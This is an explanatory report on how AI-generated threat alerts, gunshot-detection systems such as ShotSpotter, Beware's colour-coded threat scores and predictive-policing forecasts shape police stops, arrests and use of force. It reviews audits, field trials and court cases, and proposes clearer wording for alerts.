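Displaying uncertainty can also make people less careful. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a virtual reality experiment with 36 active-duty US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the others, a simulated AI also showed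 its changing threat estimate, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots.

The researchers had expected the estimates to make soldiers more accurate, but found little evidence of this. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly dressed figure an enemy, and were usually right when they did. When the figure started far away, this caution disappeared with either display. About 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong with the box alone and 33% with the dots. Both percentages are very uncertain, and their plausible ranges overlap. But the soldiers seem to have relied on the AI most when the figure was hard to see, and the AI's estimates were also least accurate at a distance.

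A confidence display can help when it shows how often the system is right, but may mislead when it shows a changing estimate of how dangerous someone is. A "90%" on a camera alert looks like a measure of how often the system is right, but it is only a score for how closely an image matches a weapon.

### "High risk" and Beware's colours

A category such as "high risk" gives an officer less information than a number does. Suppose one in 2,000 visits to ordinary addresses ends in an attack on officers, compared with one in 200 visits to addresses that the software marks "high risk". The label is correct, since the risk is ten times higher, but 199 of 200 visits to those addresses would still end without an attack. An officer who reads only "high risk" may think the chance of an attack is closer to one in two.

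Research cited by Gardony and colleagues found that people understand uncertainty better from frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", than from percentages, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers. This supports writing "1 in 200" rather than "0.5%", but nobody seems to have tested how officers respond to either compared with "high risk". The nearest field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff often followed a "mandatory" label even when it was wrong.

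Police in Fresno, California, used Intrado's Beware system, which combined commercial records with arrest records and listed who lived at an address within seconds. It then gave each person a threat score and marked them green, yellow or red, according to ABC30's *Fresno police scanning social media to assess threat*. Intrado kept its method secret, as the ACLU complained, so neither the police nor the person marked could say exactly what "yellow" meant.

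A Fresno city council member asked for his own rating at a public hearing. He was rated as not a threat, but his home was rated yellow, possibly because of a former resident. ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates* reported his objection that officers would regard anyone who stepped outside as "the yellow guy". A colour attached to an address applies to everyone there. A written alert could have told officers which resident the record concerned and when that person had lived there.

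The police department defended the score by saying that officers never saw it and that it only helped dispatchers guide the response (RTInsights' *Some Police Now Analyze Your "Threat Score"*). This is a weak safeguard, because Gillooly's Michigan study found that dispatch ratings affect how officers rate a scene, and a dispatcher who sees a red score can send more officers or add a warning. Hiding the score from officers may even make things worse, because they feel its effects without knowing that a secret calculation caused them.

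Fresno police stopped using Beware's colour-coded threat ratings in January 2016 after a public backlash, according to KVPR's *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments* (2016). Researchers could have compared stops and use of force before and after the change, but no such study appears to have been published, so the colours' effect on officers' behaviour is unknown.

### ShotSpotter's tags

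ShotSpotter's labels describe the gunfire rather than a person. Its reviewers can add that someone fired a fully automatic weapon or that there were several shooters, according to SoundThinking. Data from the DC Metropolitan Police Department also list single and multiple gunshots separately. Since 2019 the software has filtered out some sounds, such as fireworks and helicopters, without sending them to a reviewer.

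A "multiple shooters" tag is a good reason for officers to wait for a second car, and waiting gives them time to see what is going on. But the tag could also lead them to treat two people leaving the area together as the shooters, even though the reviewer has only heard the shots.

Officers arrive several minutes after the gunfire that the tag describes. In Cincinnati, police took four to five minutes to respond to an alert, or five to six minutes from the gunfire, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing doubts that many shooters or victims are still there by then. It also says researchers still need to find out which kinds of alert are most likely to involve a victim. Until they do, officers can't tell how much more dangerous a tagged alert is than an ordinary one. No published study seems to have compared stops, drawn guns or force after tagged and untagged alerts, though SoundThinking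 promotes the tags as useful intelligence.

### Unreviewed, confirmed, cancelled

An alert worded "one reviewer agreed" tells officers more than one worded "confirmed", which can mean that a reviewer glanced at an image for a few seconds or that an officer found a gun. A reviewer's glance is weaker evidence than "confirmed" suggests. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* describes face-matching research in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. A reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of a face recognition system's errors when the system is usually right.

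Status also goes out of date quickly. In shooting simulations by DRDC (2009), Canada's defence research agency, participants did better when an aid showed them where friendly soldiers were. A ten-second delay in updating the positions greatly reduced this benefit, even when participants knew about the delay. A time printed on an alert may therefore not fully protect officers from acting on an old status, but it would at least let them see when they need to ask for a newer one.

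Cancelling an alert is harder than changing one word, because people have to disregard a label they have already seen, which participants in the face-matching experiments failed to do. The cancellation may also reach fewer people than the original alert, or go unnoticed, as apparently happened at Kenwood. It should therefore replace the old message on every screen and identify the object. This recommendation is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a correction that arrived after the first label.

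### Rewriting "gun detected"

An alert that now says "Gun detected, north entrance" could say this instead:

> Camera 14, north entrance, 19:04. Software marked an object in a person's right hand as gun-shaped. One reviewer could not rule out a gun. Nobody at the school has checked. Of the last 100 alerts passed on at this site, 4 showed a real gun. Status at 19:05: NOT CONFIRMED. Image attached.

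If the reviewer then recognises the object, a new message would replace it:

> 19:06: CANCELLED. The object is a bag of chips. No response needed. This replaces the 19:05 alert.

The details are invented, and the evidence behind the parts is uneven:

| Part of the alert | What the evidence supports | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| What the software saw | Labels pull people's judgments of faces towards the label | Describing a shape pulls officers less than the word "gun" |
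| What nobody has checked | Soldiers have trouble using an unclear identification result | Saying plainly what is unknown helps officers |
| How often such alerts are true | Knowing an aid's reliability improved reliance on it in combat simulations | Officers use the figure in the same way under stress |
| Current status and time | Old information made an identification aid less useful | Officers notice the time and ask for an update |

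No published study appears to have varied the wording of an AI alert and measured how much force police used. Taylor varied a dispatcher's message and measured shooting in a simulator, while Gardony and colleagues varied an AI display but asked soldiers only to classify a figure. An experiment could combine the two by showing officers the same scenes with either the old or the new alert wording and recording when they drew a gun, handcuffed someone or fired.

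The figure an alert gives for past alerts has to come from alerts at the same stage of review. In the earlier example of a school district with 7,000 cameras, about one in 24 alerts was true after human review, compared with about one in 2,200 detections before review. An unreviewed alert that said "4 in 100" would overstate the chance of a gun by a factor of about 90. For gunshots, the alert should state how often officers found evidence of gunfire, not how often alerts were true.

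Many sites will also have too few alerts to calculate a useful figure. If none of a site's last 100 alerts showed a gun, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. With only ten such alerts, it could be as high as about 26%. A school with ten past alerts would do better to give the figure for its whole district and state that it covers the district.

Stating the true 4% chance of a gun might make staff ignore the alert. The students in the chemical plant knew that their alerts were true 18% of the time, and they acted on only one of 34. The alert should therefore also give staff a small task that they must always do, such as opening the image, so that they do not ignore it because a gun is unlikely.

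The full text would fit on a phone screen, but a dispatcher would have to shorten it for the radio. "Camera alert, possible gun, not confirmed, most are false" takes a few seconds to say. If the dispatcher has time for only part of it, "not confirmed" is worth keeping, because an officer who hears only "possible gun" cannot tell whether anyone has checked the alert.

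## What police do after gunshot-detection alerts

Gunshot alerts have a longer field record than most other AI threat alerts. Much of it comes from Chicago, which was ShotSpotter's largest customer until the city ended its contract in September 2024. Auditors and researchers there have matched alerts with what police did next to estimate how often officers found evidence, stopped someone or made an arrest. They know far less about police use of force.

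### What officers recorded in Chicago

The most detailed audit is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). It covers January 2020 to May 2021, when dispatchers sent officers to 50,176 alerts. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all alerts. Even if every alert without a recorded outcome had produced such evidence, the share would be 26% of all alerts.

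The inspectors then looked for reports of investigatory stops that carried the same event number as an alert:

| What police recorded | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one stop | 1,056 | 2.1% | 100% |
| At least one pat-down | 825 | 1.6% | 78% |
| At least one search | 342 | 0.7% | 32% |
| At least one arrest | 244 | 0.5% | 23% |
| At least one gun recovered | 152 | 0.3% | 14% |

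Most alerts led to no documented stop. But when officers did stop someone, they usually did a pat-down, feeling the person's outer clothing for weapons. They found no gun in at least 673 of the 825 cases with a pat-down. The stops involved 1,740 people in total. Officers stopped more than one person after 422 of the alerts, and as many as seven after one alert. At least 468 of the stops followed alerts that police closed without recording a crime.

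An alert can lead to an arrest unrelated to gunfire. According to one stop report, officers went to an alert for a single shot beside a building and saw a man walk out from the side of it. They stopped him, noticed bulges in his pockets and patted him down. The bulges were an open can of alcohol and a glass pipe, and the officers arrested him for possessing drugs.

Officers had reason to be on guard when responding to these alerts. A Chicago police order gave every alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warned officers that one or more offenders might be there. Officers recorded no gun crime after the large majority of alerts.

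The stop figures are probably too low. The inspectors found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share an event number with any alert. Of the 72 they sampled, 13 named a specific alert as the reason for the stop. If the sample is typical, about 250 more stops belong in the total. Adding all 1,366 would bring the total to about 3,100, or six stops per 100 alerts, but would include many reports that did not concern a particular alert. Neither total includes stops that officers never wrote up.

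Chicago police replied that ShotSpotter had detected hundreds of shootings that would otherwise have gone unreported. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, from the vendor SoundThinking, objects that the Chicago Office of Inspector General audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that its data were incomplete. Both points are fair, and the inspectors had made them too. They said their study assessed "operational value" rather than accuracy. But the incomplete records do not help the vendor's case much, because they leave the city unable to show that the alerts were worth the stops.

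The result in New York was similar. Officers there confirmed a shooting at 13% of the 940 alerts in June 2023, according to the city's comptroller. But Chicago counted gun crimes, which include illegal possession, so some of its 4,556 cases may have involved a gun that nobody had fired. Neither city's figure is the share of alerts that were correct.

### More responses, with less information

The best evidence that gunshot detection increases police responses comes from an experiment in Philadelphia. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) describes it in a review of earlier research. The experimenters chose partly at random which of 34 surveillance-camera sites got a gunshot sensor. Over eight months, police responses to reported gunfire within 800 feet of the sensors rose by more than 259% compared with the other sites, but confirmed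 shootings did not rise significantly. The experiment used another vendor's sensors, so ShotSpotter's error rate may differ.

In St. Louis, responses to gunfire rose by 80% after police installed ShotSpotter, while residents' calls about gunfire fell by about 30%. Calls may have fallen because there was less shooting, or because residents expected the microphones to alert police. In the second case, officers lost information, because a caller can say that a man in a red jacket ran north or that some teenagers are setting off fireworks, but the microphones give just a place and a time.

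An earlier study in St. Louis found that about 2% of alerts led police to ballistic evidence, such as shell casings, compared with 17% of residents' shots-fired calls across the city. This suggests that calls were much more likely to be worth a search, although people may be more likely to call about shootings that leave the most evidence.

The difference was smaller in Kansas City, Missouri. Piza and colleagues compared 11,562 shots-fired incidents in the area with microphones with incidents elsewhere, weighted to match on factors such as poverty, season and past gunfire. They left out the days around New Year and the Fourth of July. The odds that police closed an incident as "unfounded", meaning they found nothing to confirm a shot, were 18% higher in the covered area.

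The researchers' summary describes this as "18% more likely", which overstates it because an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If police found half of the incidents elsewhere to be unfounded, an odds ratio of 1.18 would mean they found 54% unfounded in the covered area, only 8% more. A later article, *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, gives the figure as 15%. Whichever figure is right, the microphones seem to have made each incident somewhat more likely to be a wasted trip, and police also had many more incidents to attend.

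Piza and colleagues also used GPS records from patrol cars to study what officers did on arrival. In Chicago, officers stopped their cars at 74% of alerts and 61% of shots-fired calls. In Kansas City, the figures were 94% and 91%. Officers also parked closer to the reported spot after an alert than after a call, by about 5 metres in Chicago and 19 metres in Kansas City. Once they were within 500 metres of the scene, Kansas City officers took about four and a half minutes to reach an alert and six and a half to reach a call, while the gap in Chicago was ten seconds.

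Officers do not seem to neglect alerts more than calls, even though they have had plenty of chances to learn that most alerts turn up nothing. But the police car never stopped at about a quarter of Chicago's alerts. GPS can't show whether officers got out of the car or what they did if they met someone. Officers who arrive sooner and closer to the scene are more likely to meet the shooter, a victim or an uninvolved passerby.

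### Stops and arrests compared with 911 calls

A stop near an alert might have happened anyway, because residents often report the same gunfire. *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares alerts in Chicago with shots-fired calls. One of its methods is a Knox test, which counts the pairs of events, such as an alert and a stop, that fall within a chosen distance and time of each other. The test then compares that count with the number expected by chance. If officers stop people because of alerts, there should be more close pairs than expected by chance.

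Piza wrote in Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024) that alerts and 911 calls prompted stops and arrests at similar levels. For most types of stop and arrest, the comparison between alerts and calls was also the same across racial groups. In a few cases, either alerts alone or calls alone were linked to more enforcement against a group, with no clear pattern. The researchers conclude that gunshot detection may not create racial disparities beyond those that already result from how police respond to reported gunfire.

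This is good evidence that officers do not treat an alert as a stronger reason to stop people than a call. It is weaker evidence about the total number of stops, because alerts can add responses. For example, a city might get 1,000 shots-fired calls a year from neighbourhoods with microphones and 1,000 from the rest of the city. If 2% of responses lead to a stop, police stop 20 people in each area. If the microphones add 1,000 responses and the rate stays at 2%, police stop 40 people in the covered area and still 20 elsewhere. A test of the chance of a stop per response would find no difference between alerts and calls, even though the number of stops in the covered area had doubled.

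In the half of Chicago covered by gunshot detection, the non-white share of the population was about twice as high as in the rest of the city, and the poverty rate was about 50% higher. Gun crime was also up to 1.5 times as high, which is the police department's reason for putting the microphones there. Residents of the covered half are therefore more likely to need the police after a shooting, and also more likely to be stopped when there was no shooting.

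When a resident calls about a shot that the microphones also picked up, a stop a few minutes later is close to both the call and the alert, so the comparison can't show which one brought the officers. It also doesn't show whether the people they stopped had anything to do with the gunfire.

The evidence of a benefit is clearer for gun recoveries. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, compared police districts that had received the microphones with similar districts that did not have them yet. Police recovered about 11% more guns in the districts with microphones, with a plausible range of about 5% to 17%. The study found no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other serious gun crimes.

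This finding is less certain than its range suggests. A 2024 report by much the same team compared individual streets in Chicago instead of whole districts, and found an increase in gun recoveries that was not statistically significant. That analysis also linked the microphones to more fatal shootings, but the later one did not. The city was also opening new intelligence centres in the same districts at about the same time. Connealy and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have been one part of a wider effort to seize guns.

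The effect may also depend on the kind of incident. Police were more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in the covered area, with an odds ratio of 1.45, but not after a non-fatal one. Police may have taken a gun from a suspect's waistband after a struggle or found it on the ground beside an empty car, so these counts can't show whether they used more or less force.

### When a history of alerts becomes a reason for suspicion

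Alerts can affect stops made weeks later. In 10 of the 72 stop reports that the Chicago inspectors read closely, officers were not responding to a particular alert but cited the area's frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting the person down. If the same share applies to all 1,366 reports in the group, officers did this about 190 times in 17 months, though the true number could be roughly 100 to 320 because the sample is small.

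In one of these cases, a man crossing the street raised his middle finger at passing officers and shouted obscenities. The officers noticed something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie and wrote that, because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby, they reasonably believed it might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. In another case, officers approached a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb and patted down a man, who was also unarmed. They later justified the pat-down partly by the "known violent area". Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from the officers and threw a loaded pistol onto a roof.

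This reasoning is weak because "an area with frequent alerts" describes a very large part of the city. Chicago averaged about 97 alerts a day during the audit, or about eight in each of the 12 districts with microphones. Most of these alerts led to no evidence of a gun crime, but every one adds to the area's reputation. A street with just as much gunfire in a district without microphones has no record of alerts, so police cannot use one as a reason to suspect its residents.

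Some of these officers may have mentioned the alerts only to strengthen their reports. But others may have been influenced by an area's reputation without writing it down, and a keyword search cannot find those cases.

US law allows this kind of argument. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly stop a person if they have a reasonable suspicion, based on facts they can state, that the person is involved in a crime. To pat someone down, they also need reason to think that person is armed and dangerous. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a person's presence in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, but that officers may consider it. A history of alerts can therefore help justify a stop but is not enough by itself.

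Federal appeals courts have upheld stops made soon after gunshot-detection alerts when other facts also supported suspicion. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), an officer in Peoria, Illinois, responded to ShotSpotter alerts before dawn and stopped the only car he saw leaving the scene. A passenger had a gunshot wound, and police found a gun in the car. The federal appeals court for the region upheld the stop based on the combination of how recent and close the shots were, how empty the streets were and how dangerous the reported crime was. The majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough, and one judge dissented. In *United States v. Jones* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the stop of a man who was the only person officers saw near the site soon after an alert.

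In *United States v. Curry* (2020), which did not involve a gunshot-detection system, officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunfire and reached the area in well under a minute. They found several men walking in a field and began to check each of them for weapons, although they had no specific reason to suspect any of them. The full appeals court held that the emergency did not justify the stop. An alert is therefore unlikely to justify stopping everyone nearby, since hearing the shots in person did not.

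An alert gives officers much less reason to suspect any one person when several people are in view. Suppose 40% of alerts are real gunfire, and the shooter is still in view when officers arrive in a quarter of those cases. If officers see one person, the chance that this is the shooter is about 10%. If they see four, it is about 2.5% for each. Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but these figures help explain why it mattered so much that the car in Peoria was the only one there. The figures depend on the share of alerts that are real, and judges in these cases had little independent evidence of that share.

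### What alerts take officers away from

Officers searching an empty street after an alert cannot answer another call. Chicago's police districts received ShotSpotter at different times, so *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) compared the change in 911 response times in districts that had just received it with the change in the others. The study's 2024 draft found that dispatchers took 23% longer to send an officer to a call, and officers arrived 13% later.

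For the most urgent calls, the delay was about one minute before dispatch and nearly two before arrival, according to the 2023 draft by Topper and Ferrazares. The arrival figure is less certain because about 45% of arrival times were missing, while dispatch times were complete. Delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which is consistent with the alerts taking up officers' time. Chicago had about 70 alerts a day in the period studied, and responding to them took about 75 hours of officers' time each day.

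The typical visit to an alert lasted about 20 minutes, compared with about 65 minutes for gun-related 911 calls before ShotSpotter was in use. The visits may have been shorter because officers had less to investigate.

These delays affect force in two opposite ways, and the net effect is unknown. Police became about 8% to 9% less likely to make an arrest on urgent calls, and 14% less likely on calls about domestic battery. Fewer arrests probably meant fewer struggles, which would offset some of the force that alerts added elsewhere. But an officer who arrives two minutes later may find that a fight has grown worse and use more force to end it. A domestic attacker whom police did not arrest may also attack again.

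The delay also depends on staffing. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025), which defends the technology against many complaints, suggests that departments hire enough staff to answer calls before considering whether gunshot detection is worth its cost. A department with spare officers might see little or no delay.

Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, which made it possible to test these findings by looking at what changed once the alerts stopped. A University of Chicago analysis published in May 2026 found that response times to the most urgent 911 calls fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in police beats (small patrol areas within a district) that used to have sensors, according to McDevitt (2026), in *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*. Mayor Brandon Johnson took the analysis as proof that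 he was right to cancel the contract.

Critics attacked it quickly. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* calls it a descriptive before-and-after comparison, not a rigorous evaluation of cause and effect. The news site CWBChicago, quoted in Chicago Contrarian's *Chicago Mayor's Political Ideology Is Costing Lives*, objected that the "before" period included a busy spring and summer, when festivals and the Democratic National Convention drew officers away from their beats. The "after" period covered autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls and those officers were back on patrol. Response times would probably have improved whatever the city did about its microphones.

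The season is a serious problem for the 4.2-minute figure but less of one for another comparison in the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. That comparison found an improvement of 2.36 minutes in beats that had lost their sensors and 1.10 minutes in beats that had never had any. Both kinds of beat went through the same winter, so the difference of 1.26 minutes is a better estimate of the effect of removing the sensors. It is also much closer to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were installed.

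Even this smaller figure could be misleading. Beats with sensors have more gun crime, and if their workload rises more in summer and falls more in winter than it does elsewhere, their response times would improve more in winter even if the sensors had no effect. Comparing the same months in different years would remove most of this seasonal bias. The UChicago Justice Project has published its data and code, so its critics could run this comparison.

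Violent crime in the beats that lost their sensors fell by 11.3% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and homicide fell by 32.1%. But crime was falling across Chicago. An earlier analysis by the same group found a similar drop, and PBS's *Shootings, Homicides Down in Areas Where ShotSpotter Removed* reported that it was roughly in line with the city as a whole and that nothing showed the removal had caused it. The figures count against the prediction that violence would surge without the sensors, and they fit with Connealy and colleagues' finding that the sensors had no significant effect on shootings.

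### Three Chicago cases

In March 2021 a Chicago police officer shot and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. ShotSpotter had reported gunfire in the Little Village neighbourhood at about 2:30 a.m. Officers arrived within minutes and found Toledo with a young man. Both ran, and an officer chased Toledo down an alley, shouting at him to stop and show his hands. Body-camera video shows Toledo turning with his hands raised as the officer fires. Investigators found a handgun behind a fence beside him, and frame-by-frame video indicates that he had let go of it less than a second before the shot. Prosecutors decided not to charge the officer.

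Johnson later cited ShotSpotter's role in this killing as one reason for cancelling the contract. The alert sent officers to that street at that moment, but it was apparently correct, since surveillance video seems to show Toledo's companion firing at a passing car. If a resident had called instead, the same officers might have arrived a little later, or found the street empty. The chase and the gun in Toledo's hand probably influenced the officer's decision to shoot more than anything he had heard on the way. The case shows how quickly a response to an alert can become a shooting, but one case is not enough to tell whether responses to alerts end in shootings more often than responses to calls.

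A false alarm nearly had the same result in January 2024. Officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert on the city's West Side heard a loud bang, and one of them fired at a boy who was setting off fireworks, according to the city's police oversight agency. Nobody was hurt. We would expect this kind of error from the experiments on dispatch messages, since an officer who has just been told of gunfire is likely to hear the next bang as a gunshot. But an officer on an ordinary patrol might have made the same mistake after a sudden bang nearby.

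Michael Williams's case, often cited in the same debate, involves a different risk. He spent nearly a year in jail after prosecutors used ShotSpotter evidence to charge him with murdering a passenger in his car. He said someone outside had fired into the car through an open window. In 2026 Chicago agreed to pay him $500,000. The city's contract with ShotSpotter had included a warning that the system could not be relied on in most cases to detect shots inside vehicles, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*.

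The company was not a party to the lawsuit. In its reply to the settlement, SoundThinking (2026) points out that its system identifies gunfire, not people, and that police arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert. The company is right about the timing, so the case offers little evidence of how officers behave when they rush to a scene. It does show that an alert can harm someone long afterwards if investigators use it to prove something the system was not designed to detect.

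The same lawsuit alleged that officers responding to an alert arbitrarily arrested and jailed another plaintiff, Daniel Ortiz, according to CBS News. The suit also sought to represent everyone in Chicago whom police had stopped because of an alert.

### What stops and arrests reveal about force

None of these audits and evaluations measured use of force as an outcome, so they don't show whether officers draw their guns more often after an alert than after a call. Piza and colleagues measured officers' movements, crime, evidence, stops and arrests. Connealy and colleagues looked at shootings and recovered guns, and Topper and Ferrazares looked at response times, arrests and injuries to victims. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, an evaluation in Detroit, covers crime, emergency calls, response times and solved cases.

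Stops and arrests are still worth counting because they are steps in escalation. In the Chicago records, alerts preceded at least 1,740 stops in 17 months, and pat-downs were common during these stops. A pat-down is physical contact that the person is not free to refuse, but agencies do not usually report it as force. Some of these stops would have happened without the alerts.

The older national figures, which show force in about 1% of police contacts and 20% of arrests, allow a rough estimate of how often these stops involved force. If those rates applied and officers made one arrest after each of the 244 alerts with an arrest, they would have used force in about 49 arrests and about 15 of the other 1,496 stops. That makes 64 incidents, or about 1.3 for every 1,000 alerts.

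But these rates come from ordinary police work. If officers who expect a gunman are twice as likely to use force, the total is about 130. If expecting a gunman makes them more careful, and they wait for a second car before approaching anyone, it could be below 64. The number of stops and arrests would be the same whether officers used force at the ordinary rate, more often or less often, so these records cannot show which is closest to the truth.

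Piza's comparison with 911 calls narrows the question a little. If alerts and calls lead to stops at similar rates, any difference in force per response has to come mainly from what happens during the stop. The lack of a suspect description could matter most then. Without a description to rule out most passers-by, officers who know only that shots were fired have to judge people by how they behave when a police car pulls up.

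Researchers could learn more from records Chicago may already have. They could compare reported force in districts with and without microphones, before and after the alerts stopped in September 2024, using the same months of each year. The comparison could include incidents in which officers pointed guns, where they had to report them. Police shootings are so rare that this comparison would detect only a very large change in them. Pointed guns and physical struggles are more common, so researchers could tell sooner from those whether officers used less force without the alerts.

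## What police do with crime forecasts, risk scores and AI-written intelligence

A gunshot alert concerns one loud sound and loses most of its usefulness within minutes. A crime forecast covers a place for a shift or a month, and a risk score can stay attached to a named person for years. Forecasts and scores shape what officers expect before anything has happened, so they can affect far more encounters than a single alert. They are also harder to prove wrong. For example, a forecast that gives a street a 25% chance of a burglary may be right even if no burglary happens.

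### How software forecasts crime in a place

Forecasting software usually divides a city into small boxes and estimates the risk in each. Los Angeles police tested a model borrowed from earthquake research, in which each crime temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* as:

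*λₙ*(*t*) = *μₙ* + the sum, over past crimes *i* in the box, of *θωe*^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μₙ* is the box's usual rate of crime, *tᵢ* is the time of a past crime, *θ* is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and *ω* is the speed at which the effect fades. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day, a burglary at first adds 0.02 expected crimes a day to its box, and this addition halves about every seven days. The boxes with the highest rates go on the officers' map.

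HunchLab, the software that Philadelphia police tested, builds several hundred decision trees, each of which corrects mistakes left by the earlier ones (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*). It can use past crimes, the time of day, bus stops, schools, rents and household incomes.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a simpler model, which the research organisation RAND evaluated. It used seven facts about each 400-foot square, including recent property crimes, 911 calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and whether anyone on probation or parole lived there. The map showed a square in red if the model gave it at least a 60% chance of a property crime in the next month. When the department checked the model against crimes from late 2011, the chance in red squares was only 25%. Officers who believed the 60% figure would have expected crime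 in more than twice as many red squares as actually had it.

Forecasts for a single shift are correct even less often. In the five Philadelphia districts where police carried on as usual, 68 property crimes were reported in and around the chosen boxes over 450 eight-hour shifts, so at least 85% of those shifts had no reported property crime there. The software had to choose three boxes a day in every district, even quiet ones, so it might be more accurate in normal use.

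### One round of the feedback loop

Forecasts depend on crime records, and those records depend partly on where officers go. Suppose areas A and B each have 100 drug offences a month. Residents report none of them, and officers record one for every five hours they patrol. Last month officers spent 60 hours in A and 40 in B, simply out of habit. The software now ranks A higher, so the department sends most of its patrols there:

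| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Real offences each month | 100 | 100 |
| Offences recorded last month | 12 | 8 |
| Patrol hours this month | 80 | 20 |
| Offences recorded this month | 16 | 4 |

After one round, A has four times as much recorded crime as B, up from 1.5 times, although the two areas have the same amount of real crime. If the department had divided its hours in proportion to recorded crime, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5, but it could not have told from its records that the difference was false.

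In a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that biased arrests could start such a feedback loop in the earthquake-style model. Adensamer and Klausner also criticise that model for ignoring feedback.

The feedback loop is much weaker for crimes that victims report. If residents report 30 burglaries in each area wherever the patrols go, and the software counts only those reports, the next forecast gives the areas the same risk. The Los Angeles trial tested forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims. Shreveport's model also used juvenile arrests, which depend more on where officers patrol.

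In the example, the loop moves 20 hours of patrol from B to A without adding any. Officers will probably stop more people in A and fewer in B, so force can become less fairly distributed even if the city's total use of force stays the same.

### Field experiments in three cities

Police and researchers have tested place forecasts in randomised trials, but they designed the trials to measure crime:

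| Trial | Comparison | Effect on crime | Data on stops, arrests or force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, 2012 | Overtime patrols in forecast squares (three districts) or in recent hot spots (three districts) | No significant difference | Stop cards in the forecast districts only; force not an outcome |
| Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Boxes chosen by software or by a police analyst, in three divisions | 7.4% drop with software, 3.5% with analysts; the gap is within the margin of error | Arrests; no stops or force |
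| Philadelphia, 2015–2016 | Three ways of using forecasts, or none, in 20 districts | 31% less property crime with a marked car, but the plausible range is from 73% less to 78% more | None |

In Shreveport, the same kind of map led to different policing under different commanders. Officers in two districts stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the road when there was a sidewalk, and checked their records. They searched people who had warrants or serious records, arrested them if there were grounds, and politely asked the others for tips about property crime. In the third district, officers focused on truants and drugs.

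The number of these stops depended on how much overtime officers worked. Officers in the forecast districts filed 274 stop cards in July, when they worked 1,316 hours on the project, and 32 in October, when they worked 418. The department had not collected the cards systematically before the trial, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts increased the number of stops.

One of the commanders also stopped judging officers by their total arrests and looked instead for arrests of people with serious records or for serious crimes. Property crime in that commander's districts was 35% lower than in the comparison districts for the first four months, but the difference did not last. RAND could not tell whether the tactics, the additional hours or chance had caused the early difference.

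*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the Los Angeles trial and a similar one in Kent, England. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, several of these researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold the software. Brantingham and Mohler, who worked on the original trial, also wrote the later study of arrests.

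That study found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between software days and analyst days. After adjustment for the number of days, there were roughly twice as many arrests in the boxes on software days (326) as on analyst days (169). But the boxes chosen by the software also had about twice as much reported crime, so there were about nine arrests per 100 crimes on software days and ten on analyst days. Total arrests across the three divisions did not rise significantly.

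The software therefore seems to have moved arrests into its boxes without adding to the total, though people living in those boxes still faced more arrests. The test for racial differences could also have missed a moderate change. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the software's. With so few arrests, the true difference in that share could be anything from a drop of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

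Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that stops and searches might have increased without a change in arrests, but consider this improbable. Yet by their own figures, only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles department's contacts with the public are arrests, so officers could make many more fruitless stops with little effect on the number of arrests. Any force used during those stops would not appear in the study.

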